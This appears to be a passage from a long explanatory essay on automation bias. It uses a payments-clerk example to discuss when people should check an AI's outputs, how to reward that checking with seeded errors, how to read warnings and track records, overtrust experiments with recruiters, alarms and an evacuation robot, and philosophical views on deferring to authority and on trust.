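The second theorem covers only the case where a single pay rule has to sustain effort at every error rate. A company that knows its program's error rate can design a rule for that rate. Suppose p is 0.2 per cent and the company pays a bonus only if all 500 payments in a batch are correct. The clerk earns the bonus about 37 per cent of the time if she checks nothing and about 90 per cent of the time if she checks everything. Checking the batch costs her $1,000 of effort, so a bonus of about $1,860 is enough to make checking worthwhile. That comes to about $3.40 a payment on average, compared with more than $1,100 under the linear scheme. However, she loses the bonus in about one batch in ten even if she checks every payment, and a cautious worker would want more money for that risk. The company also has to find every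 error in the batch and make the batches larger as the program improves.

Both theorems also rely on pay never being negative. If the company could fine the clerk $1,111 for each error she missed, she would check at an error rate of 0.2 per cent. Her expected fine would be only about 22 cents a payment, but few clerks would accept such a contract.

### Paying for seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose making the AI wrong on purpose. On a small, random share of tasks, the company shows the worker an output it knows is wrong and pays a bonus if the worker corrects it. The paper calls these seeded errors sentinel tasks. They differ from ordinary spot checks because a worker who copies the AI always fails them.

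If the share of seeded tasks is ρ and the bonus is b, the worker chooses the effort e at which ρ × μ(b) × q′(e) equals c′(e), where μ(b) is the value of the bonus to the worker. The AI's own error rate doesn't appear in this condition, so the incentive stays the same however accurate the AI becomes. In the paper's simplest case, where q(e) = e, c(e) = e²/2 and the worker values each dollar equally, the chosen effort is ρ × b.

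Suppose one in a hundred of the clerk's payments contains a seeded error, such as two swapped digits in the supplier's account number. A $2 check is worthwhile to her if 0.01 × 0.9 × b exceeds $2, so a bonus b of about $222 for each seeded error she catches is enough. Over 10,000 payments, she would catch about 90 of the 100 seeded errors and earn about $20,000, or $2 a payment. These bonuses just cover the cost of her checks, but the company must also pay to prepare the errors and make sure that none of them leads to a real payment.

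That makes checking affordable, but whether it is worthwhile depends on the error rate. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the company would spend $2 a payment on bonuses and save $18. At 0.1 per cent, it would spend $2 to save 90 cents, so it should let the clerk stop checking. Seeded errors can bring the clerk's threshold for checking into line with the company's, but they don't justify checking when the error rate is below the company's threshold.

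For the scheme to work, workers have to know the share of seeded tasks and respond to it rationally, and the company has to know how effort affects accuracy. Most importantly, workers must not be able to recognise a seeded error before checking, or they will check the seeded tasks and ignore the rest. Partial recognition is less of a problem. If the clerk believes that an ordinary-looking payment has a 0.8 per cent chance of being seeded, instead of 1 per cent, a bonus of about $278 will still make her check.

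Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI made and people corrected, since these would not look artificial. A company can also alter correct outputs, which is easier to do in quantity but more likely to leave a pattern. With numerical answers, a small error may look acceptable even to a careful worker, but a large one is obvious at a glance.

The paper's tests use simulated workers. In one, the task was to estimate from a limited number of labels how many people approved of a candidate's messages after the 2020 US election. Combined with a method for choosing which items to label, the scheme reached the same precision as the alternatives for about 80 per cent less money, and for about 70 per cent less on a set of protein data. The method still did better than the alternatives when the workers responded only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as the model predicted. But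 these workers still calculated their best response to a bonus, so the simulations can't show how tired or distracted people would behave. Airports test this more directly by inserting images of fictional weapons into baggage scans.

### The recruiters and the better AI

The experiment in Dell'Acqua's working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* has become a popular illustration of the idea that better AI makes people careless. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and judge the applicants' mathematical ability, which he knew from an international test of adult skills. A random subset of the recruiters received recommendations from an AI, and he varied the AI's quality.

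*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. Those with the worse AI spent more time on the résumés, were less likely to accept its recommendations automatically, and improved as they went along. More experienced recruiters drove these effects. In an excerpt from his book *Co-Intelligence* published by Big Think, Ethan Mollick wrote that the recruiters with high-quality AI became lazy and careless, and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none.

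Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, questions that summary. Assuming the regression was linear, he estimates from its results that recruiters were right 72.3 per cent of the time without AI, 75.4 per cent with the worse AI and 74.4 per cent with the better one. If he is right, recruiters with the better AI did slightly better than those without AI, and only one percentage point worse than those with the worse AI.

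Collins also points out that the better AI was right 85 per cent of the time by itself. The recruiters who used it would have made about 11 more correct decisions in every hundred if they had followed it without reading any résumés. On this measure they relied on the AI too little, and Collins concludes that companies should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

His point shows that the checking rule is incomplete, because it assumes that a check never turns a correct output into a wrong one. If f is the chance that it does, and that mistake also causes a loss of L, a check is worth making only when p × d × L is greater than c + (1 − p) × f × L. When the machine is very accurate, even a small f matters. If the clerk's program errs once in a thousand payments and she wrongly changes one correct payment in a thousand, her checks do slightly more harm than good even if they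 take no time.

The claim that the worse AI produced better work rests mainly on a different measure, the recruiters' confidence in each decision, which they rated from 1 to 5. According to Collins, this was the measure of quality that the paper highlights from its preregistration (the plan a researcher files before collecting data). The group with the worse AI did significantly better on it, but only narrowly and after some control variables were added. The two groups had also read different descriptions of their AI. One group read that its AI was 85 per cent accurate, had been performing "very well" and had made "a few" mistakes. The other read that its AI was 75 per cent accurate, had been performing "well" and had made "some" mistakes. It therefore isn't clear whether the recruiters responded to the numbers or to the wording.

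Collins suspects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, and he wants to see the experiment repeated with the descriptions mixed. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. A recruiter who has heard that an AI is more reliable has less to gain from reading carefully, so spending less time on each résumé may have been sensible.

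## Why do people discount a warning about a machine that has been right so far?

A clerk's program has marked a payment "pay", but the bank's system shows a red notice beside it because the supplier's account number failed verification. She has seen hundreds of these notices, and nearly every time she looked into one, the payment was fine, so she clicks this one away. This payment is probably fine too, but skipping the check may still be a mistake.

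### A warning can be probably false and still worth a check

Suppose a program gets one payment in 1,000 wrong, and a warning appears on 90 per cent of the wrong payments and 5 per cent of the correct ones. Out of 100,000 payments, the program gets 100 wrong, and the warning appears on 90 of them. It also appears on 4,995 of the 99,900 correct payments. So only 90 of the 5,085 warnings, or about 1.8 per cent, point to a real error.

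Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in the form of odds. Before the notice, the odds of an error are 1 to 999. The notice is 18 times as likely to appear on a wrong payment as on a correct one (90 per cent against 5), so it raises the odds to 18 to 999. An error is still unlikely because the odds were so low to begin with.

When a payment has a notice, the clerk has to judge whether the program is wrong and whether to check. The program probably isn't wrong, but that is a bad reason to skip the check, which costs $2 and saves about $16 on average. These figures assume that an uncaught error loses $1,000 and that a check catches nine errors in ten. On the same assumptions, checking a payment without a notice saves less than 10 cents.

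People easily confuse the two, partly because checking the notices, though the better policy, is unrewarding. At 200 payments a day, the clerk would check about ten notices, which takes half an hour. She would find a real error about once every six working days, after some 60 checks that turned up nothing. If she bore only $100 of each loss, a check would be worth about $1.60 to her, and ignoring every notice would make sense for her, though not for the company.

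Treating a warning as proof is also a mistake. If the clerk refused every payment with a notice, she would turn away about 55 genuine bills for each wrong one. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine because of one message made this mistake.

Sometimes it is right to ignore a warning. If following up a notice cost $40 in telephone calls, it would cost more than the $16 it saves. If the notice appeared on half of all correct payments instead of 5 per cent, the chance of an error after a notice would be only 0.18 per cent, and even a $2 check would not be worthwhile.

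Several independent warnings can make an error likely even when each is probably false by itself. Suppose the warehouse manager also writes that the goods never arrived, and that such a message is 18 times as likely when the payment is wrong as when it is right. If this warning is independent of the first, the chance of an error rises to about 24 per cent, and a third independent warning of the same strength would raise it to 85 per cent. If the clerk dismisses each warning as probably false, she puts the chance back to one in a thousand every time. Two notices based on the same faulty data would not raise the chance in this way.

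### When the record no longer applies

The 1.8 per cent figure depends on the recorded error rate, which may differ from today's. The table shows how to interpret the same notice at three error rates.

| Program's error rate | Chance of error after a notice | Chance of error without one | Notices per 200 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.01% | 10 |
| 1 in 50 | 27% | 0.2% | 13 |
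| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1.2% | 27 |

If suppliers have changed their invoices and the program now gets one payment in ten wrong, two notices in three are true. The notice looks the same as before, so a clerk who relies on her memory of false alarms will dismiss it when she should take it most seriously.

She doesn't need to be sure that conditions have changed. Suppose she thinks there is a one in twenty chance that the error rate has risen to one in ten, and that otherwise it is one in a thousand. The chance of an error after a notice is then almost 10 per cent, more than five times the figure based on the old record alone. People who discount a warning because of a good record often assume, without noticing, that today's cases are like the old ones.

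The number of notices is also evidence. At the old error rate, the clerk sees about ten a day. If she sees 27, either the program's accuracy or the system that issues the notices has probably changed. She could miss this if she judged each notice separately.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Statisticians have a rule of thumb, the rule of three, that after n cases without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n. A thousand payments without an error therefore show only that the error rate is probably below 0.3 per cent.

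The 3 comes from finding the failure rate above which a clean record would be surprising, meaning that it had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. A program that fails with probability p gets n independent cases right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For example, a program that errs on 0.3 per cent of payments would still get a thousand in a row right about one time in twenty.

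Laplace's rule gave a best guess of 99.9 per cent for the chance that the next mark is right after a thousand correct ones. The rule of three gives a cautious upper limit on the error rate, which matters more for deciding whether to stop checking. On the earlier figures, checking ordinary payments stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 0.22 per cent. A thousand marks without an error are not quite enough to establish that; the clerk would need about 1,350.

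Only cases that she has checked count towards n. If she opened one in ten of the thousand invoices, her clean record is 100 cases and the limit is 3 per cent. The cases also have to resemble the one in front of her. If 50 of the thousand were in foreign currency and she checked them all, the limit for foreign-currency invoices is about 6 per cent. She can infer little from the thousand about an invoice layout introduced after she checked them.

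### How skipped checks improve the record

People rarely keep a careful count of how often a machine is right. They tend to count errors they didn't notice as successes and warnings they never investigated as false alarms, so the machine's record seems to improve without any new evidence.

Suppose the program processes 10,000 payments and gets ten wrong. The notice appears on about 509 payments, of which nine are actually wrong. The clerk opens one payment in ten, whether or not it has a notice, and finds about one mistake. If she counts the 9,000 unopened payments as correct, she will think the program made about one mistake in 10,000 payments, when it made ten.

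The notices look just as bad. She investigated about 51 of them and found one real error, which is close to the true rate of 1.8 per cent. If she counts the other 458 as false alarms, only one notice in 509 seems to be real, or 0.2 per cent. At that rate a check would save about $1.80 on average and cost $2, so she concludes the notices aren't worth her time. She then investigates fewer of them, finds fewer real errors and has even more apparent false alarms to count. She could correct the mistake by leaving every case she didn't investigate out of the denominator.

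Some errors come to light without a check, but they are an unrepresentative sample. If the program wrongly holds a genuine bill, the supplier calls to ask for the money, but a supplier it pays twice may say nothing. The clerk therefore hears about most of the wrong "hold" marks and few of the wrong "pay" marks, which are the expensive ones.

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, studied how people check a machine less as its record of success grows. They asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari, with a robot at home feeding their cat. Each day, participants chose between an enjoyable day trip, with no way to call home, and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat and call for help. As the robot kept succeeding, participants' trust rose rapidly and they checked less. In the fourth week it failed on three consecutive days, and the cat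 died if the participant had gone on the day trips.

No real cat was at risk, and it is partly reasonable to check less after a run of successes. But 21 days without a failure is a short record. By the rule of three, it is compatible with a robot that fails about one day in seven. Ullrich and colleagues also gave some participants a demonstration of the robot's skill or reports from other users, but these had little or only temporary effect compared with the participants' own experience.

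### False alarms

A clerk who investigated every notice would still find that nearly all of them were false. *Cry Wolf* (1984), by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, describes laboratory experiments in which he threatened participants with an electric shock and then cancelled the threat. When he threatened them again, their bodies showed weaker signs of fear. Reduced fear weakens one of people's reasons to act on a warning, though it doesn't mean they will ignore it.

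In 1995, James Bliss and colleagues found that most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, a habit that psychologists call probability matching. If the clerk did this, she would look into about one notice in 50. That is hard to justify, because if the notices are all alike, either all of them are worth checking or none are. Someone who matches probabilities uses the chance that a warning is true to decide how often to act on it, which is another form of the confusion between the two judgements.

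Alarms also affect people while they are silent. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish compliance, acting when an alert appears, from reliance, not acting while there is no alert. Joachim Meyer had drawn this distinction in earlier work. Because "reliance" has a wider meaning elsewhere in this subject, "complying with alarms" and "relying on silence" are clearer terms.

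In principle, how readily people comply with an alarm should depend only on how often alarms are true, and how far they rely on silence should depend only on how often silence means that all is well. If an alarm system never misses a fault but often sounds for no reason, people should double-check its alarms and relax completely between them.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, published in *Human Factors* in 2007. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group worked without help, and another had an aid that sounded an alert for every fault and gave no false alarms. A third group's aid caught all 40 faults but also gave 32 false alarms.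 The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 faults. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

When a true alarm sounded, students with the false-alarm aid took 1.69 seconds on average to report the fault. Students with no aid took 0.91 seconds on comparable trials, so the false-alarm aid slowed people down. Students with the perfect aid took 0.41 seconds. Students whose aid missed faults took 0.37 seconds to respond to its alarms, and they were right to respond quickly because those alarms were always true.

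However, the students still paid attention to the false-alarm aid, reporting a fault after 93 per cent of its true alarms and 35 per cent of its false ones. They seem to have checked the gauge before deciding, which was sensible because only 40 of the aid's 72 alarms were true. The gauge was hard to read, so checking it took time and did not always give the right answer.

Their behaviour while the aid was silent was harder to justify. The aid never missed a fault, so they could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet during these silences they tracked the target worse than students with the perfect aid, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Missed faults, by contrast, made students watch the gauge more but did not slow their response to alarms. Rice and McCarley reported the same asymmetry in 2011.

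Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, and often annoying, so people may decide the aid is bad overall without distinguishing between its two kinds of error. The frequent alarms may also have drawn the students' attention to the gauge. Each group had only eight students, and the researchers left one of the 32 out of the analysis, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

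After each trial, the screen flashed green or red to show these students whether their response was correct, so they learned whether each alarm was true. The clerk finds out only about the notices she looks into. The students' aid also gave alarms that were true more than half the time, while only about one in 56 of the clerk's notices is true. Her trust in the notices could fall much further than the students' trust in their aid, and with less justification.

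Wagner (2021) notes in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that many people respond to a fire alarm by assuming it is false and doing nothing. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began. Wagner and his colleagues hoped that a robot could persuade people to leave, but expected to have trouble getting anyone to trust it.

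### The robot in the smoke

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), each participant followed a robot to a meeting room, and for half of them the robot guided badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. When it made mistakes, it led the volunteer into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. The volunteers, mostly college students, did not know the study's true purpose.

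While each volunteer completed a survey with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The volunteer then opened the door and saw the robot, now lit in red, directing people towards an exit at the back of the building. There were exit signs over the doorway they had come in through. All 26 participants followed the robot, including the half who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier.

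The figure of 26 excludes four people. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that 30 people began the test, but two never left the room and the researchers removed two others. The group that saw bad guidance was also small, and a result of 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about a fifth.

The researchers then ran smaller follow-up tests. In one, an experimenter told volunteers that the robot had broken down, and five followed it anyway, according to Computerworld. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Two people followed its directions and two stayed beside it. Robinette told R&D World that, across all the tests, 37 of 42 people followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit (*Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?*, 2016). All five who did not follow it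 were therefore in the follow-up tests.

A good record cannot explain these results. The volunteers had known the robot for only a few minutes, and half of them had only seen it guide them badly on a single walk. If the volunteers had judged the robot by its record, the two halves should have behaved differently, but they did not.

Participants may have trusted the robot before the experiment began. Robinette compared the result with people's trust in satellite navigation, and some participants told the researchers that they had followed the robot because of its sign. Participants could also have reasoned that a robot built for emergencies would be better at knowing the fire exits than at finding a meeting room, so its poor guidance to the room was weak evidence about how it would perform in an evacuation. Georgia Tech's account partly fits this explanation, since participants began to question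 the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

Urgency is another possible explanation. The researchers surmise that the robot became an authority figure for people who had little time to think. Ullrich and colleagues add that people in danger may welcome someone or something to share the blame if things go badly. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. This is consistent with danger making people more willing to follow, but the robot in those simulations was virtual, so the danger was not the only difference.

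The experimental setting could explain the same behaviour without any unusual trust. The volunteers had begun the study by following the robot, so when it later pointed somewhere else, they may have thought that following it was still their task. They may also have believed that there was no danger. Wagner, who worked on the experiment, acknowledges that it is hard to stage a convincing emergency because people know they are in an experiment. A volunteer who took the smoke for part of the study had no reason to check where the robot was going.

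The urgency explanation applies only to people who believed in the fire, and the no-danger explanation only to those who did not. The volunteers may have included both, but we can't tell from the number who followed how many there were of each. It would help to know how many people would follow a human guide, or a plain arrow on the wall, to the same back door.

In a later virtual experiment that Wagner describes, people were much less willing to follow robots. When each robot only pointed people to the next one, at most 27 per cent followed. When a single robot led the way to the exit, 75 per cent followed if it had made no earlier mistake and no crowd was running in the opposite direction. An earlier mistake alone reduced the figure to 60 per cent, and the crowd alone reduced it to 45 per cent. When people had seen the robot make a mistake and then saw the crowd, fewer than 12 per cent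 followed, a much larger drop than the two separate drops combined.

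## Should you set your own judgement aside for a better judge?

The clerk's program judges payments better than she does, so when it marks a bill "pay" and she thinks the company should hold it, she is usually the one who is wrong. Philosophers disagree about what she should do with her own opinion. She could weigh it against the program's mark, giving the mark much more weight. Or she could leave it out of the decision. Philosophers call this second option preemption, meaning that an authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons instead of being weighed with them.

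### Raz on authority

The idea comes from legal and political philosophy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz asked when a person ought to obey someone else. He wrote in *The Problem of Authority* that the difficulty is to justify "subjecting one's will to that of another".

Raz's answer is the normal justification thesis. An authority is legitimate for you if you are likely to act better on the reasons you already have by following it than by relying on your own judgement. Someone who wants to pay exactly the tax they owe should follow a good accountant if the accountant's figure would be closer to the right one than their own. Raz called this the service conception of authority because the reasons still belong to the person who follows.

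Raz's preemption thesis adds that an authority's instruction replaces some of a person's other reasons for acting. In his example, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who considers their arguments before deciding. If the loser then weighed her decision against the same arguments, he would count them twice and the dispute would start again. He may still think she was wrong, because the thesis restricts only the reasons he acts on.

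People must also be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* treats this condition as a weak point in Raz's account. The condition is a practical problem for the clerk, because if everyone followed every mark, nobody would find out when the program stopped being reliable enough to follow.

### The argument from success rates

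Raz's main argument for preemption assumes that, on some kind of question, the authority is right more often than you. When you disagree about a yes-or-no question of that kind, exactly one of you is right, and more often it is the authority. If you can't tell which disagreements are the exceptions, then each time you overrule the authority you replace a more probable answer with a less probable one, so you do best by never overruling it.

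Suppose the clerk's own opinion of an invoice is right 98 per cent of the time, the program is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100,000 payments, they disagree on about 2,096, and the program is right in 1,998 of those cases. The table compares four ways of handling the disagreements.

| What the clerk does when she disagrees | Wrong decisions per 100,000 payments |
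|---|---|
| Always follows the program | 100 |
| Follows her own opinion half the time, at random | 1,050 |
| Always follows her own opinion | 2,000 |
| Follows her own opinion only when she feels certain | 80 |

The argument still applies if you only give the program's judgement extra weight. Raz imagines someone who makes up her own mind first and then adds some weight to the authority's side. She becomes as accurate as the authority in the cases where this changes her mind, but she is still wrong more often than it is in the cases where she overrules it.

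The last row shows what happens if she can pick out the exceptions. It assumes that she feels certain in 60 of the disagreements and is right in 40 of those, so overruling the program in all 60 prevents 40 errors and causes 20. Raz allows for this, since someone who knows where an authority is weak has reason to deny its authority there. But she would have to feel certain that the program was wrong on 40 of its 100 wrong marks and on only 20 of its 99,900 correct ones. That is about 2,000 times as often when the program is wrong as when it is right. Few people have doubts that selective, and she can't know whether hers are unless she records how they turn out.

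The argument is about overruling the program, and much less doubt is needed to justify checking it. If wrongly paying and wrongly holding a bill cost the same, she should overrule the program only when it is more likely wrong than right. A doubt that raises the chance of an error from 0.1 to 1 per cent is a poor reason to overrule it, but on the earlier figures it is a good reason to open the ledger. If she finds a duplicate there, she knows more about that payment than she could learn from the program's track record.

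Someone who always defers also accepts some avoidable mistakes. In the example, the clerk's own opinion would have been right in 98 of the 100 cases the program got wrong. Rocchè, in *The Authority of Law and Indirect Theories of Decision-Making*, counts Raz's view among the theories that recommend an imperfect way of deciding because it does best in the long run. *Against Deference to Authority* proposes replacing Raz's reasons for excluding other reasons with justified habits of obedience. Habit better describes the clerk in her third month, since she never decided to exclude anything, but a habit can also continue after whatever justified it is gone.

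### From action to belief

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account to belief. She holds that you should believe on authority if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth that way than by working the matter out yourself. You then adopt the authority's belief. As Christoph Jäger summarises her view in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), you also replace all your earlier reasons with one, that the authority believes it. The review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that an object can be such an authority, so the clerk's program could qualify.

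Constantin and Grundmann, in a paper also titled *Epistemic Authority*, defend a more limited version. They rely on undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think that some evidence doesn't support what it seems to support. Suppose some objects look red to you, and a trustworthy colleague says that they are under a red light. Their appearance is then no longer evidence of their colour, however vivid it is. Constantin and Grundmann argue that an expert's belief undercuts a layperson's evidence in a similar way, because it gives her reason to think that someone has already assessed that evidence better than she can.

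Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* that a layperson who adds her own evidence to an expert's verdict will most likely reach an irrational conclusion. Her conclusion will differ at least slightly from the expert's, and a conclusion that differs is most likely irrational, because the expert has considered the same evidence and is better at assessing it.

He limits the argument to cases where she has no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside the field, or that the evidence permits several equally rational answers. The limit on evidence matters a great deal with machines. The clerk's program has processed the invoice, the order and the past payments, but not the warehouse manager's message that the goods never arrived. She should therefore still give that message full weight, but not her hunch about an amount the program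 has also processed.

Jennifer Lackey defends the rival view, that an expert's word is strong evidence that a person weighs with everything else she knows. Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority*, argues that someone who has good reasons for a belief but doesn't use them loses her justification for it, and should base the belief on those reasons as well as on the authority. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, argue that preemption is false given reasonable assumptions about reliability.

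The two sides agree about most of the clerk's payments, because someone who weighs the evidence properly will nearly always follow a program that is right 999 times in 1,000. The sides disagree about the rare output that looks absurd.

### Can a believer who preempts reject an absurd claim?

Lackey objects that if your own reasons no longer count, you have no grounds for rejecting an obviously false claim. Zagzebski's example is a doctor who tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. She answers that you can withdraw your judgement that the doctor is an authority. Grundmann, who is on Zagzebski's side of the debate, thinks this answer fails. If your medical reasons have no weight, they can't justify rejecting the doctor's authority, just as seeing more red-looking objects can't show that the light is white.

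He replies that preemption removes only the reasons that belong to the expert's field. The patient can still reason that she would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors gave them. She can use logic against a biologist whose theory contradicts itself, or basic physics against a forecaster who predicts that it will rain potatoes. She can also consider how many people independently reach the same answer. Grundmann imagines 1,000 laypeople, each right slightly more than half the time, who do the same calculation independently and all get the same result. Their shared answer outweighs that of an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time.

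On a yes-or-no question, six people who judge independently and are each right 60 per cent of the time would be enough to outweigh that expert. It would take 18 such people to outweigh the clerk's program.

Grundmann considers eight absurd claims and finds that a layperson can reject six. The other two are the claim about the pills and a pastor's teaching that women are morally inferior to men. He concedes that it could be rational to accept either in an isolated community with no access to other experts. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* likewise defends preemption only partially, allowing that people may rationally disagree with authorities in a limited range of cases.

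Grundmann accepts this drawback because experts' true claims also often seem absurd. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host then opens another door with no prize behind it and lets the contestant switch to the remaining one. Switching raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three, but about 85 per cent of people stay with their first door.

That defence suits a physicist better than a payments program. Discovering surprising truths is part of a physicist's work, but a program that approves a bill for €4 million of printer paper has probably made a mistake. A chess engine is more like the physicist, since its best moves can look like blunders to a strong player. How far to trust the impression that an output is absurd depends on how often that source's absurd-looking outputs have turned out to be right. Grundmann would resist this, because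 he holds that an impression that has lost its weight can't count as a sign of error. But a record of how such outputs turned out is evidence about the source that the source has not already assessed.

Jäger finds it odd that a person should drop her own reasons for a belief when an authority holds the same belief for the same reasons. For example, a student who has proved a theorem would have to believe it only because her teacher does. Jäger also thinks that a good authority should help people to understand, which they can't do without using their own reasons.

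Grundmann replies that even when a layperson and an expert agree, the expert's word is safer to rely on, because the layperson may have been right by luck. The layperson can accept the answer first and come to understand it later by practising the reasoning herself. Once she regularly reaches the expert's answers, she has become an expert too. This works for a student, who has time set aside for practice, but a clerk with a quota may never get to practise, which would leave her less able to recognise a wrong answer.

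### Great mistakes and clear mistakes

Raz distinguished large mistakes from clear ones. Suppose someone adds up thirty numbers, and exactly one of them is not a whole number. If the total is a whole number, it is clearly wrong, though perhaps by less than one. Another total may be wrong by thousands, and nobody will know without doing the addition again.

If people could disregard an authority whenever it made a great mistake, they would have to repeat its reasoning every time to check for one. They can notice a clear mistake without repeating the reasoning, so an authority could still do its job if its clearly mistaken instructions were not binding. Raz declined to say whether such instructions are binding.

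Grundmann's restaurant example, which he takes from David Christensen, fits the same distinction. Five friends split a bill of €242, and one of them says that each owes €450. The others can see that this is wrong without doing the division, because a share can't be larger than the whole bill. If he had said €58, someone would have had to do the division to find the correct share, €48.40.

Some of the clerk's warnings reveal clear mistakes. If the ledger shows a payment in March against the same invoice number, or the account number differs from the one on file, she only has to compare two numbers. She has to telephone to confirm the warehouse manager's message, but she doesn't have to repeat the program's analysis. The bank's red notice is usually false, so it doesn't reveal a clear mistake, but it shows her where to look for one. Her feeling that an amount is wrong is the weakest of these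 warnings until she finds something to compare the amount with, such as last year's bill from the same supplier.

The experiments differ in the same way. Skitka's students and the pilots with the false engine fire could have seen the machine's mistake by reading other instruments. Dratsch's radiologists could find a wrong rating only by reading the mammogram themselves, which was the judgement the AI was supposed to help with. A radiologist with good evidence that the AI reads scans better than she does could defend deferring to it on Raz's terms. The students have no such defence, because they knew the gauges were accurate.

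### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

A clerk who deliberately sets her doubt aside must first notice it, but in practice the doubt may never occur to her. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes a form of trust in which people rely on something while putting its reliability out of mind. When Nguyen trusts the ground, he walks on it while thinking about other things. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, he still relies on the ground, but he tests each step. He also quotes a trail-running manual that tells runners not to trust wooden bridges and stiles. Runners may have to step on them anyway, so the manual advises slowing down and paying attention.

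This kind of trust is a disposition, and it comes in degrees. A climber who generally doesn't question her rope still trusts it, even if she worries about it for a moment. Nguyen thinks people need such dispositions because their minds are limited, and they couldn't get through a day if they questioned everything they depended on. Trust lets an outside resource directly guide a person's thought and action. Nguyen follows his online calendar to the next appointment much as he would follow his own memory.

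The same trust can lead people to act on a machine's errors. If a calendar is wrong, a person who has stopped questioning it goes to the wrong room without deciding to take a risk. An alarm may briefly interrupt her trust, but a contrary reading on another screen probably won't, since she would look at it only if she already doubted the machine.

Arnon Keren goes further in *Trust and Belief* (2014), arguing that to trust someone is to see a reason against taking precautions in case they let you down, and that this reason preempts the ordinary reasons for precautions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* has an example that supports him. If you trust a colleague to drive straight home but secretly follow his car the whole way, you no longer seem to trust him. Other precautions are compatible with trust, such as a parent buying extra insurance before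 lending a teenager the car.

Some philosophers defend preemption about belief with a similar argument. They say that trusting an authority means lowering one's guard, and so giving up one's own reasons. Jäger, in *The Trust Argument for Preemptionism*, denies that this argument supports preemption.

Even if Keren is right about people, part of his reason seems not to apply to machines. Checking up on a friend takes time, and it can also hurt the friend and damage the friendship. The clerk can't offend the program by ringing the supplier, so her only reason for skipping the call is the time and effort it would take, which she can compare with the likely loss from not checking. Her manager may take offence if he chose the program, but that risk comes from her relationship with him rather than with the program.

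### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers would say that the clerk doesn't trust the program. Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by how people react when it fails. Suppose a colleague passes your door every day at five to twelve, and you use this as your signal to go and teach. If he doesn't come one day, you may be disappointed, but you can't complain. If he had promised to knock and didn't, you would feel betrayed. Baier thought that trust involves counting on another's goodwill, which objects don't have. Katherine Hawley replaced goodwill with commitment, which also excludes objects, since a shelf that collapses under a vase has made no commitment to hold it. Karen Jones wrote that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, though she allowed that some agents might be artificial.

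Nguyen replies that people do feel betrayed by objects. Climbers feel it when a rope goes bad, and survivors of earthquakes say they no longer trust the ground. He compares this to feeling betrayed by one's own memory or shaking hands, because the person had made the object part of how she acts, and when it fails, a part of her fails. He doesn't claim that anyone can blame a rope, and he accepts that trust in agents is a separate kind of trust.

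Sanford Goldberg suggests instead that people who feel betrayed by a device are really blaming its makers. That can't explain why people feel betrayed by the ground, which nobody made. It also doesn't fit a climber with an old rope, who wants to know what that rope has been through and doesn't care about the manufacturer's intentions.

Paul Faulkner's distinction between predictive and affective trust removes much of the disagreement. In predictive trust, a person relies on someone or something to do its job, expects that it will, and is disappointed if it fails. In affective trust, she also thinks the other party ought to prove dependable because she is depending on them, and failure can be a betrayal. Even if affective trust in a program makes no sense, the clerk can have predictive trust in it and can stop questioning it in the way Nguyen describes, and either attitude is enough to make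 her stop checking.

The distinction matters more once something has gone wrong. The program made the clerk no promise, so she has to take her complaint to the people who sold it or told her to use it. If the program uses machine learning, its developers may be unable to explain why it approved the payment.

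## How does trust in machines compare with obedience to people?

Suppose the clerk's finance director, rather than the program, tells her to pay a bill that she thinks is a duplicate. She may comply because he has nearly always been right about such bills, which is also why she follows the program. But she may also comply because he outranks her and she remembers that the last person who argued with him lost a bonus, and neither of these reasons applies to the program.

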